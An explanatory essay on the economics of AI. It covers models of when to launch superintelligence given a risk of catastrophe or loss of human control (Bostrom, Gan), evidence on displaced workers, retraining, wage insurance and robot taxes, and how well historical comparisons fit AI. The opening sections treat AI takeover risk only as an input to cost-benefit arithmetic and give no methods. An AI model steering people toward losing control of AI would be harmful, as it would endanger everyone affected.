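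If AI kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it at once, with a chance x that it kills everybody, would then raise life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, the average number of years people have left without it. This is true for any risk below 97 per cent. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent. Bostrom then adds the option of waiting for a safer launch, which this comparison leaves out.

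Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400) and k the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Another year of waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk is above

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + k)

If safety work cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, k is about 0.105 and the threshold is 18.6 per cent. The waiting times below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and are calculated without discounting future years of life.

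| Yearly cut in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The best wait is longest when safety work moves at a moderate speed. When the work is very slow, people gain little by waiting, and when it is very fast, they don't need to wait long. Discounting future life at 3 per cent a year can also change the best plan substantially. With a starting risk of 50 per cent that falls by 1 per cent a year, discounting changes the best plan from launching at once to waiting 29 years.

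Bostrom also thinks researchers will learn fastest just after they have built a very capable system, because they can test the system itself. He therefore favours developing it quickly and pausing briefly before wide release, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In his scenarios with a starting risk of 20 per cent, the pause lasts from zero to 16 months. He adds that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

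Much of the hurry comes from counting only living people. If a government instead wanted to maximise humanity's chance of survival, the risk of delay would be that something else, such as a nuclear war, destroyed humanity first. If that risk is 0.1 per cent a year and a successful AI would remove it, the same reasoning gives a threshold of about 0.9 per cent. With a starting risk of 20 per cent and safety work that cuts it by a tenth each year, the government should wait 29 years instead of eight months. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), an earlier model of this kind, still found that accepting a risk of a few per cent could easily be rational.

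Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work, but says they matter to any final judgement. Among people alive now, he argues, the old and the sick would gain most from an early launch, while the young and healthy would lose less by waiting. The mathematician Olle Häggström, responding in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's arithmetic is sound, but his conclusion depends heavily on whether AI would bring lives of 1,400 years, for which there is no evidence yet.

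### Buying safety with a year's delay

Bostrom takes the speed of safety progress as given, whereas the economist Li Gan makes it depend on computing power. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), inspired by proposals to pace AI, describes an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. A regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control, below a ceiling, and to let no advance arrive more than a year late, so that a rival does not overtake.

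In Gan's scenario, going at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The alternative has two stages:

1. For twelve months, the company uses all its compute for safety research and does not advance its models.
2. It then repeats the full-speed path over 18 months. Its compute has quadrupled in the meantime, so research on stronger models needs only 12.5 per cent of it instead of half, and safety research gets the rest.

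This cuts the chance of catastrophe to 8 per cent. Customers get nothing for 30 months, but the company loses only 13 per cent of the services' value over five years, because the services would have been much smaller in those months than later.

In this scenario, the two promises are compatible only if safety research is productive enough. The strongest model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so research has to halve the danger almost six times. If research is as productive as Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months with all compute on safety, and the whole task takes about 17 of the 30 months available. If research were less than 57 per cent as productive as that, no policy could keep both promises. The 8 per cent risk figure assumes 69 per cent of that productivity, the least at which Gan's plan works. At the productivity Gan assumes, the risk would be 2 per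 cent.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, based the figures of 18 months and 75 per cent on judgement, not measurement. It also judged that a strict safety regime would cut the risk to about 40 per cent. Gan treated that regime as a one-year pause and used the estimate to calculate that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 per cent of all later danger. The model's value for the productivity of safety research is therefore derived from the forecasters' judgement.

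Others put the danger much lower. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25 per cent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 per cent. If the risk at full speed were 25 per cent, the same proportional reduction would lower it to a little under 2 per cent.

Slowing down can also raise the risk of catastrophe. Each step to a stronger model carries some risk regardless of pace, and a dangerous model adds more risk the longer it is in the world. If safety research achieved nothing, limiting the compute for stronger models would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the world would spend longer with each dangerous model.

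Gan and Bostrom also disagree on when to pause. Gan finds that an early pause is best if the lessons from weak models still apply to strong ones. If safety research tripled in productivity as models improved, and half of the early lessons stopped applying, the best time to start the pause would be about nine months into the 18-month period. Bostrom's later pause rests on similar assumptions.

Some of the safety gain needs no delay. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), considers moving compute from customers to safety research while leaving the pace of development unchanged. This cuts the risk from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the initial risk is lower. Customers lose 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received during the 18 months.

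### Which numbers anyone can measure

Each of these models turns on a few quantities, and people know much more about some of them than about others.

| Quantity | Models it drives | What people can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary death rates | Bostrom | Statisticians measure them well, but nobody knows how far AI would lower them |
| Growth from the technology | Acemoglu and Lensman; Jones | Visible mostly afterwards, and hard to see in the early years of a productivity J-curve |
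| Attitude to risk | Jones | Economists infer it from ordinary choices, which may be a poor guide to extinction |
| Whether people can go back | Acemoglu and Lensman; Gans; Koh and Sanguanmoo | A government can test it by withdrawing a technology from a few places |
| Chance of disaster | All | Mostly expert opinion; Acemoglu and Lensman took a survey median of about 10 per cent and doubled it |
| Productivity of safety research | Bostrom; Gan | Nobody has measured it in terms of reduced danger |

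Whose lives count and how much weight future years deserve are moral questions that no measurement can settle, but better evidence could help establish how productive safety research is. In Gan's scenario, if regulators could rule out a productivity lower than the one assumed, the cost to customers of keeping both promises would fall from 13 per cent of five years' services to 4.1 per cent.

Testing the technology itself also helps. When Bostrom adds safety tests to his model, the best plan is to decide when to launch based on the test results, rather than fix a date in advance. In one scenario, tests lengthen the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cut the risk at launch from 20 to 17 per cent. In another, they shorten the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but raise the risk by about 1.5 percentage points. People are better off on average in both scenarios, as long as whoever decides on the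 launch is willing to act on a bad result.

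## Which policies have reduced the harm to people who lose out?

The models of waiting add up gains and losses across a whole society, so the total can be favourable even when a weaver or telephone operator loses her trade and gets nothing in return. A change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do. Since the 1960s, governments have offered such workers retraining, cash and help in finding work. Economists have evaluated several of these schemes well enough to estimate how much of the loss each one offsets.

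### What a displaced worker loses

Workers who lose their jobs often lose more income after they find work again than while they are unemployed. *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) used Pennsylvania's administrative records to follow people who had spent at least six years with one employer and left between 1980 and 1986, when the employer's workforce had shrunk by 30 per cent or more. The comparison group was workers who kept the same job throughout. Those who lost their jobs at the end of 1981 had earned $2,804 a year less than the comparison group in the late 1970s, and by 1986 they earned $8,008 less. Displacement was therefore still reducing their earnings by about $5,200 a year, or 24 per cent of their former average of $21,868. Across all the displaced workers in the study, the loss after five years was about 25 per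 cent.

That figure could be too low, because Jacobson and colleagues left out the quarter of displaced workers who never appeared in the state's wage records again. They couldn't tell which of these workers were unemployed and which had moved away. Including them would have added about 15 percentage points to the loss. The figure could also be too high, because the comparison group was people who never left their employer, who are unusually fortunate, and because half of Pennsylvania was in a deep slump. The 25 per cent applies to long-serving workers, who made up about 18 per cent of Americans displaced in those years.

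*The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss Across Countries* (Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues, 2022) found that choosing a comparison group as the Pennsylvania study did can double the estimated loss from displacement. It matched each displaced worker with a similar one who had not lost a job in a mass layoff, using the same rules in seven European countries. The workers were 50 or younger and had been in their jobs for at least three years.

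| Country | Earnings loss after one year | Earnings loss after five years | Fall in the chance of having a job after five years | Fall in daily pay of those in work after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 18% | 12% | 4 points | 4% |
| Sweden | 20% | 11% | 4 points | 8% |
| France | 20% | 12% | 6 points | 7% |
| Austria | 39% | 22% | 9 points | 12% |
| Portugal | 35% | 24% | 17 points | 5% |
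| Italy | 40% | 28% | 18 points | 7% |
| Spain | 46% | 33% | 16 points | 17% |

Most of the difference in losses between northern and southern Europe comes from people who stopped working altogether. Of the workers laid off in Spain, Italy and Portugal in 2010, 15 to 25 per cent had still not found a job five years later, and this was more common among women than men. The Spanish data start in 2007, just before a long slump, so they probably overstate the country's usual losses.

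People who found work often earned less because they had moved to a worse-paying employer. Some firms pay all their staff more than other firms pay similar people, and the loss of that premium explains about a third of the fall in pay in Spain and all of it in Portugal. This limits how much training courses can help, because a laid-off car worker may have lost a job at a firm that paid well without losing any skill.

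Countries that made more use of active labour market policies, such as training, job-search help and subsidised jobs, had smaller losses, according to a press release from VATT (2022), a Finnish research institute that took part in the study. Strict employment protection and high union coverage did not reliably predict smaller losses. Seven countries are too few to show whether the policies caused the difference, since countries like Denmark and Spain differ in many other ways, but the finding is a reason to examine each policy separately.

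### Retraining

The main American programme for displaced workers was Trade Adjustment Assistance, which paid for up to two years of training and extended workers' unemployment benefit while they trained. It covered people who lost their jobs because of imports or because their employer moved work abroad, but not people replaced by machines. Workers laid off together petitioned the Department of Labor, and an investigator decided whether they qualified.

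People who train differ from people who don't, so comparing the two groups is a poor way to measure the effect of training. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman 2018) instead uses the fact that some investigators approved petitions more readily than others, and that groups of workers were assigned to investigators almost at random. Suppose lenient investigators approve 70 per cent of petitions and strict ones 50 per cent, and workers whose cases went to lenient investigators later earn $2,000 more on average. The extra 20 workers approved in every 100 must account for the difference, so approval raises their earnings by $10,000 on average.

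Using records for about 300,000 workers, Hyman found that those who took up the programme gave up roughly $10,000 in income while they trained, but earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years. About a third of the gain came from higher pay and the rest from working more. In the worst-hit areas, participants were 20 percentage points more likely to move to another local labour market and 28 points more likely to change industry. The yearly gain had disappeared by the tenth year. Hyman suspects the skills went out of date, since most participants had taken short vocational courses.

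A gain of $50,000 over ten years would offset about half of ten years of losses like those in Pennsylvania, which come to around $10,000 a year in 2010 prices. The programme was also expensive. Hyman estimates its rate of return at between zero and 9.1 per cent, counting training, extended benefits and forgone pay as costs. The lower estimate is harsh, because the benefits were income for the workers as well as a cost to the government.

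By contrast, an earlier official evaluation, *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012), found little gain for participants compared with similar people who had claimed ordinary unemployment benefit. But the participants had lost their jobs in 2005 and 2006 and many finished training during the Great Recession, while the comparison group had looked for work when jobs were still plentiful. The study also followed people for only four years. Hyman's method is better at separating the programme's effect from differences between the people, but it measures the effect only for cases on which investigators might have disagreed.

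*What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2015) collected 857 estimates from 207 evaluations of active labour market programmes, such as training. On average, the programmes raised the share of participants in work by 1.6 percentage points within a year of finishing, 5.4 points in the second year and 8.7 points after that. A few very successful programmes raise these averages, and the medians are 1.0, 3.0 and 4.9 points. Where researchers followed the same participants over time, the effect did not rise on average after the second year, so the later increase reflects which programmes researchers chose to follow for longer.

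Training does little at first because people on a course stop looking for work, but it helps later. Job-search help has a smaller effect that comes quickly and stays about the same. Temporary public jobs do little at any stage. Average gains were smaller for older workers, who often have the most to lose. Few of the studies behind these findings compared benefits with costs.

The best results come from courses that prepare people for particular jobs with local employers. Katz, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, reviewed four randomised trials of eight such programmes, with 6,465 participants. Among them, Per Scholas in New York taught computer support for 15 weeks, and Year Up gave young adults six months of classes and a six-month internship. The programmes raised earnings by 14 to 38 per cent in the year after training. The three trials that lasted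 five years or more still found gains of 12 to 34 per cent at the end.

Most of the gain came from better-paid jobs rather than a higher chance of having one. That fits what Bertheau and colleagues found about employers' premiums, since these programmes got people into industries that pay well. But staff screened applicants before the lottery, with reading and maths requirements and sometimes drug tests, so the results describe motivated people, mostly on low incomes, who were ready for the course. They may not apply to a 55-year-old machinist. One provider, St. Nicks Alliance, achieved almost nothing despite following the same model as three others.

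The evidence on workers in occupations exposed to AI is new. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, in *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, studied 1.9 million publicly funded training courses in the United States from 2012 to 2024. They compared trainees with similar people who had received only job-search help. For people from highly exposed occupations, training raised earnings by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and $3,000 by 2022 to 2024. Most of the increase came from moving into occupations less exposed to AI, which will help only as long as those occupations keep hiring. The comparison is weaker evidence than random assignment would give, because the people who chose to train may have been more determined.

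### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a job at lower pay. American workers aged 50 or older who qualified for Trade Adjustment Assistance could choose it instead of training and receive up to half of the difference for up to two years. A worker who went from a $40,000 job to a $32,000 one would get $4,000 a year.

Eligibility for wage insurance depended on age, so Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, could compare people who were just over 50 when they lost their jobs with people who were just under. Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which might lead some people to stop working. To remove that effect, the researchers made the same comparison among workers whose petitions the Department of Labor had rejected, and who could not get wage insurance at any age.

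Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years than those just too young to qualify, but the difference had disappeared after four. Not counting the subsidy, they earned about $18,000 more over the four years, compared with an average of $68,630 for the younger group. They also spent about four fewer months out of work. The study found no sign that the subsidy tempted people into jobs with lower pay or worse employers, which they might have regretted once it ran out. It didn't help people move into growing industries, though some of its early supporters had hoped it would.

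The scheme paid for itself, because the government saved on unemployment benefit and collected more tax. The saving might be smaller for workers with only ordinary benefits, which run out sooner than the extended benefits that workers in the scheme could claim. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier comparison in Virginia, suggests that wage insurance and retraining have similar long-run effects on jobs and earnings. If so, wage insurance is the better choice for people near the end of their careers.

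The design of wage insurance matters a good deal. A Canadian trial covered 75 per cent of the gap between workers' old and new pay but required them to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and many couldn't. A German scheme made workers apply before they started the new job, and few did. The effects of both were small or too uncertain to measure.

### Denmark, and who gets the vacancy

Danish employers can dismiss people fairly easily. In return, unemployment insurance replaces up to 90 per cent of a person's former pay, subject to a ceiling, for up to two years. Recipients must meet caseworkers, apply for jobs and join courses. Kreiner and Svarer (2022) report that Denmark spends more on active labour market programmes than any other OECD country. High turnover keeps most spells of unemployment short, according to IZA World of Labor's *A flexicurity labor market during recession*, but it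 also gives firms less reason to train people who may soon leave.

In a randomised experiment in Denmark in 2005 and 2006, job centres gave some of about 5,000 unemployed people much more intensive help than usual. *The Wage Effect of a Social Experiment* reports that the people who got this help were more likely to find work in the short term but earned lower wages when they did.

Part of that success may have come from participants taking jobs that other jobseekers would have got. Suppose 100 people in a town are looking for work, half of them in a programme, and there are 40 vacancies. Without the programme, each half would fill 20. With it, participants fill 26 and the others 14. Comparing the two groups would show a large gain, even though the same number of people find work either way. Gautier, Muller and colleagues, in *Estimating Equilibrium Effects of Job Search Assistance*, found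 a similar effect in Denmark. After a programme began, unemployed people who were not in it found jobs more slowly than similar people in other regions. Their model suggests that extending the programme to everyone would lower welfare.

Most results for training and wage insurance come from comparing people who got help with people who didn't, so they may partly reflect people who got help taking jobs that others would have got. *Wage Insurance* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024) also warns that employers might offer lower pay if many applicants had a subsidy to make up the difference. Programmes that teach a skill employers can't otherwise find should be least likely to take jobs from others, because they can fill vacancies that would have stayed empty.

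### Closing the German coal mines

Some governments have slowed displacement. In 2007 the German federal government, two states, the mining company and the union agreed to end subsidised hard-coal mining by 2018. The industry still employed about 33,000 people. Underground miners could leave at 50 and surface workers at 57, with payments that lasted until their pensions began, and the company moved younger miners between pits or helped them into other trades. The last pit, in the Ruhr town of Bottrop, closed in December 2018 with almost no compulsory redundancies.

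British miners had a much harder time. Most lost their jobs in the decade after the strike of 1984–85, often with large lump-sum payments. Juan-Pablo Rud and three colleagues estimated that miners' earnings fell by 80 to 90 per cent in the first year after they lost their jobs and had not recovered fifteen years later. They put the lifetime loss at four to six years' pay.

Nobody has run an equally careful comparison for the German miners, so the evidence for the scheme's success is mainly the redundancies it avoided. Subsidies cost around €2.5 billion a year when the parties signed the agreement, or about €75,000 per miner, and they kept uneconomic pits producing a polluting fuel. Early retirement worked well for the miners, but it did not bring new employers to the region or create the jobs that younger people in the same towns needed. Gelsenkirchen, once one of the Ruhr's major mining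 towns, still had one of the highest unemployment rates in Germany after the last pit closed.

### Taxing robots and slowing automation

Economists usually advise governments to let firms produce as efficiently as they can, and then to tax the winners and help the losers. A tax on machines goes against this advice because it reduces output. Three groups of economists have worked out conditions that make it worthwhile anyway.

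In *Inefficient Automation*, Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi consider workers who take years to find new work and cannot borrow in the meantime. Suppose a new machine costs a displaced worker £1,000 this year but, by making the economy richer, brings her £1,300 in five years. At 4 per cent interest, that £1,300 is worth £1,068 today, so she would come out ahead if she could borrow. If she can't, she may have to cut back on food or lose her home, and she might reasonably prefer £1,000 now to £1,500 later. The firm ignores this when it decides to automate.

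Beraja and Zorzi conclude that automation should go considerably more slowly than firms would choose. The last few machines a firm installs barely pay for themselves, so delaying them costs its owners very little and spares displaced workers a loss when they can least afford it. In the 2022 version of their paper, slowing automation raised welfare by about 4 per cent, and it still helped when the government also provided generous social insurance. They would not slow automation permanently, because the argument stops applying once displaced workers have settled into new jobs.

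Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, consider people who chose routine occupations before robots became cheap and are now too old to change. A robot tax supports their wages, but it should be temporary, because young people need to see that routine work pays badly if they are to choose something else. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning, in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, consider a government that can tax income but cannot identify who has lost income to robots. If robots widen the gap between high and low wages, taxing them slightly reduces the redistribution that income tax must achieve. They calculate the size of the tax from evidence on how robots affected wages at different levels in the United States.

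| Model | Tax on robots | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Beraja and Zorzi | Enough to slow automation considerably | Until displaced workers have moved to new jobs |
| Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles | About 5 per cent in the first decade and 2 per cent in the second | Until today's routine workers retire |
| Costinot and Werning | 1 to 3.7 per cent | No fixed end, but the best rate can fall as automation spreads |

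Taxes of the size in the last two rows would barely slow a fast-moving technology. If a machine gets 30 per cent cheaper every year, a 5 per cent tax delays the fall in its price by about seven weeks. Such a tax would raise some money and protect a few jobs, but slowing automation as much as Beraja and Zorzi recommend would take a much stronger policy.

A robot tax is also hard to write into law. Officials would have to decide whether a spreadsheet or a self-service till counts as a robot, and firms could move production to a country without the tax. Ricardo feared the same outcome if governments discouraged machinery. Better borrowing terms or longer benefits would address the cause in Beraja and Zorzi's model more directly than a tax, if governments could deliver them to the right people in time.

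Many tax systems already tax labour more heavily than equipment. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at more than 25 per cent and equipment and software at about 5 per cent. Taxing both at the same rate would remove a subsidy for replacing people and, unlike a robot tax, would not require a definition of a robot. South Korea moved in this direction in 2017, when it decided to reduce a tax credit for investment in automation. The United States did the reverse in July 2025, when Congress permanently allowed firms to deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately.

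### Proposals made for AI in 2025 and 2026

Governments have mostly promised training. Under the American AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Labor Department is to use existing money to retrain people displaced by AI, and to study AI's effect on jobs. Britain promised in 2025 to teach AI skills to 7.5 million workers by 2030. The US Congress extended federal student grants to job courses of 8 to 15 weeks from July 2026. Courses qualify only if at least 70 per cent of students finish and 70 per cent find work, which is a sensible safeguard because results vary widely between providers.

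In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a robot tax and a 32-hour work week with no loss of pay. A month later, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would require large companies to report layoffs caused by AI. New York State had already added a question about automation to the form employers use to give notice of mass layoffs.

In 2024 the International Monetary Fund advised against special taxes on AI, which it thought would hold back productivity, and preferred stronger unemployment insurance and better taxation of income from capital. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood argue that if AI replaced most human work, governments would lose much of their income tax revenue and would have to rely first on taxing consumption and later on taxing the AI systems themselves.

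AI companies have made some bold suggestions. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested a "token tax" that would take perhaps 3 per cent of the revenue from each use of a model, which he said was against his own financial interest. That October, Anthropic published a list of ideas from economists, including adjustment assistance for workers displaced by AI and public funds that would own shares in AI companies. OpenAI promised in September 2025 to certify 10 million Americans in AI skills by 2030, and in April 2026 it proposed a public wealth fund and trials of a 32-hour week.

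These companies sell the technology that would displace the workers, so their proposals deserve the same scrutiny as Edison's safety advice. Courses in using AI create customers for them, and Anthropic's list also included faster permits for data centres. Public money for displaced workers would weaken the case for slowing the companies down. These interests don't make the ideas wrong, and the company that proposed a token tax would lose money if it passed. But Congress is unlikely to pass one, so the company loses nothing by proposing it.

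| Proposal | Evidence from similar schemes | What governments have done |
|---|---|---|
| Job courses run with employers | Strong for applicants who pass a screening | American grants for short courses began in 2026, though employers need not be involved |
| General courses in AI skills | Little on later earnings | Britain and others are offering them |
| Adjustment assistance for AI layoffs | The trade version raised earnings for about ten years | Not enacted |
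| Wage insurance | Strong for workers around 50, untested on a large scale | The American scheme has closed to newly displaced workers |
| Public wealth fund that pays everyone | Alaska's oil dividend has not reduced employment, but it is far smaller than a wage | No national fund of this kind for AI in the United States |
| Token tax | None | Not enacted |

Congress let the American programme with the best long-run evidence lapse. The Department of Labor has been unable to accept new petitions for Trade Adjustment Assistance since 1 July 2022, and wage insurance for newly displaced workers ended with it. By December 2024, 995 petitions covering 150,058 workers were waiting for decisions that the department could not legally make, according to the steelworkers' union fact sheet *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination*.

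The Century Foundation, an American think tank, has proposed opening the programme to everyone who permanently loses a job to trade, technology or a major change in government policy. The Labor Department would keep a list of occupations affected by automation, so that workers wouldn't have to prove that a machine had replaced them. A narrower bill to revive assistance for trade went to a House committee in March 2026 and was still there in September. LegiScan's *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026) lists 29 sponsors for the bill, all Democrats.

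## How well do the historical comparisons fit artificial intelligence?

Governments designed retraining and wage insurance for people who had lost work to imports or earlier machines. Those schemes may also help people who lose work to AI, but only if AI displaces people in a similar way. Likewise, any other lesson from the weavers, the telephone operators or the steamboats applies to AI only if the two cases are similar in the relevant way.

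### What a comparison has to share

When dial telephones replaced operators, young women's overall employment hardly changed. To expect the same for young people with AI, we would have to assume that AI will take over one occupation while others keep hiring. AI would also have to spread at a similar speed, since AT&T needed two or three years to prepare each switch and many operators left in the meantime. And young people would need institutions like the schools that taught typing and the firms that hired beginners.

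People who call AI the new electricity or the new printing press seldom say which property they are comparing. Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, argue that this leads governments to regulate the wrong thing. They separate a technology's structural effects, which follow from how it works, from its contingent effects, which depend on what people choose to do with it. The production of thousands of identical copies was a structural effect of printing. The split in the Catholic Church was contingent, because reformers also needed translations into everyday languages and protection from local princes. Structural effects should recur wherever the mechanism does, but contingent effects should recur only if the people and institutions are similar too. The two kinds of effect can be hard to tell apart. A comparison can also mislead because the past event did not happen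 as people assume. For example, Crafts found that labour's share of income hardly fell during Engels' pause, the period of slow wage growth in industrialising Britain that some economists expect AI to repeat.

### How fast people took it up

Generative AI has spread faster than electricity, the personal computer or the internet, if everyone who uses it at all is counted. The table shows American figures.

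| Technology and users | Counting from | Share reached | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity in homes | First central power station in New York, 1882 | About 40% | 40 |
| Electric motors in factories | First electrically driven factories, about 1883 | Just over half of machine power | 36 |
| Personal computers, adults | First mass-market machine | 20% | 3 |
| Internet in homes | End of limits on commercial traffic, 1995 | About 42% | 5 |
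| Generative AI, adults | Release of ChatGPT, November 2022 | 40% | Under 2 |
| AI in firms, to make goods or services | Release of ChatGPT, November 2022 | About 10% | Nearly 3 |

The starting dates are partly a matter of choice. The internet's forerunner connected its first computers in 1969, and counting from then lengthens the internet's adoption time from five years to 31. Electricity was also harder to spread, because a company had to run a wire to every house, whereas anyone with a phone could open a chatbot. Farm households got electricity more than 30 years after towns did, according to Anthropic (2025). Anthropic, which sells AI, reports that the share of American employees using it at work doubled from 20 to 40 per cent in two years.

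AI also improves and gets cheaper unusually fast. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard test has been falling about 13-fold a year. Getting 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025, and four hundredths of a cent less than 18 months later. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5 per cent in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

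Such a fall in cost leaves workers much less time to adjust. Suppose a person does a task for £20 and a machine does it for £500. If the machine's cost falls by 30 per cent a year, it undercuts the person after nine years, long enough to train for other work. If the cost falls 13-fold a year, it does so after 15 months. The example makes AI look more capable than it is, because a test question is much tidier than a job, but it shows why a comparison with looms or motors can mislead even when the mechanism is the same.

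### Why quick uptake need not change production quickly

The survey behind the 40 per cent figure, by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, also asked people how much they used AI. In a World Bank talk called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan pointed out that people used AI in only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours in August 2024. If people get a quarter more done while using AI, that raises output per hour across the economy by 0.125 to 0.875 per cent. A year later the economists put the share of hours at 5.7 per cent, which on the same assumption would raise output per hour by about 1.4 per cent.

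Many businesses also began using the internet without changing how they worked. Chris Forman, Avi Goldfarb and Shane Greenstein found that by the end of 2000 about 89 per cent of larger American workplaces used it for basic purposes such as email and browsing, but only about 13 per cent had used it to change how they did business. Factory owners had done the same with electricity when they replaced the steam engine with a motor but left the drive shafts in place.

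Part of the delay comes from steps that the new technology does not speed up. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) uses drugs as an example. Suppose, with invented figures, that finding a drug takes four years and testing it in patients takes six. If AI finds drugs twelve times faster, the four years become four months, but the whole process only shortens from ten years to six years and four months, making it about 1.6 times as fast. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether regulators can make trials faster without making them less safe, which would do more for patients than a better model for finding drugs.

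The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose risk estimates Gan used, disputes this reasoning in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its reply to Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor. It argues that the boldest adopters, not the most cautious, determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that buys software to predict sepsis needs meetings, contracts and training courses, while a doctor who wants a second opinion from ChatGPT needs only a phone. The reply cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

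Narayanan and Kapoor use much lower numbers in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, citing an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 per cent of doctors had asked a chatbot for help with a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. The two surveys asked different questions, so neither refutes the other. But the critics have noticed that the comparison with electricity leaves out who decides when adoption starts. Factory owners decided when to electrify because workers couldn't bring their own motors, whereas doctors and lawyers have started using AI before their employers had a policy on it.

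The critics' best example is the AI companies, which have few regulators to satisfy and know their own tools well. In October 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, according to the company's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). Such heavy use goes far beyond a few minutes with a chatbot, and it is happening in the industry whose work determines how fast AI improves.

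Economy-wide productivity figures cannot yet settle the argument. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that one would expect weak effects so far if AI is spreading slowly, but also if it is at the bottom of a productivity J-curve.

### What AI has done to jobs so far

The clearest sign of displacement comes from payrolls. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare occupations that AI can affect a great deal, such as software development, with those it affects less. The paper also controlled for changes that affected a whole firm. If a struggling firm cuts most of its staff by 10 per cent and its young programmers by 25 per cent, only the extra cut is counted as an effect of the programmers' exposure to AI.

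"Canaries in the Coal Mine?", first released in August 2025, found a 13 per cent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The November 2025 version put the decline at 16 per cent. It found that employers had mostly changed how many people they employed rather than what they paid, and that the decline was concentrated in jobs where AI does the work rather than helping people do it. The decline remained after excluding technology firms or jobs that people can do from home. The August 2026 revision, with data through June, finds a gap of 19 per cent, but no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of displacement across the economy.

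A gap of 19 per cent could arise even if employers dismissed none of these young workers. For example, employment in exposed jobs could have stayed the same while employment in less exposed jobs grew by 23 per cent. The figures also don't show what happened to the people who would once have taken the exposed jobs.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for effects of AI on unemployment, using the monthly household survey from which the government calculates the unemployment rate. They expected any effect to be easiest to see in the summer, when new graduates look for work, and in 2026, when AI had become common in workplaces. Recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or of young people without degrees.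 Including people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

Both findings can be true. When the dial telephone arrived, a study of payrolls would have found a collapse in operator jobs, while a study of young women's unemployment would have found almost no effect, because they took other jobs. If young Americans are now doing the same, the important question is whether those jobs are worse, which neither study measures. Fairlie and Wu's survey also includes far fewer young graduates than ADP's records, so it could miss a modest rise in unemployment.

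The two studies differ on remote work. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations that people can do from home, which might mean employers are moving such jobs abroad or want beginners in the office. The payroll study still found its gap after excluding those occupations.

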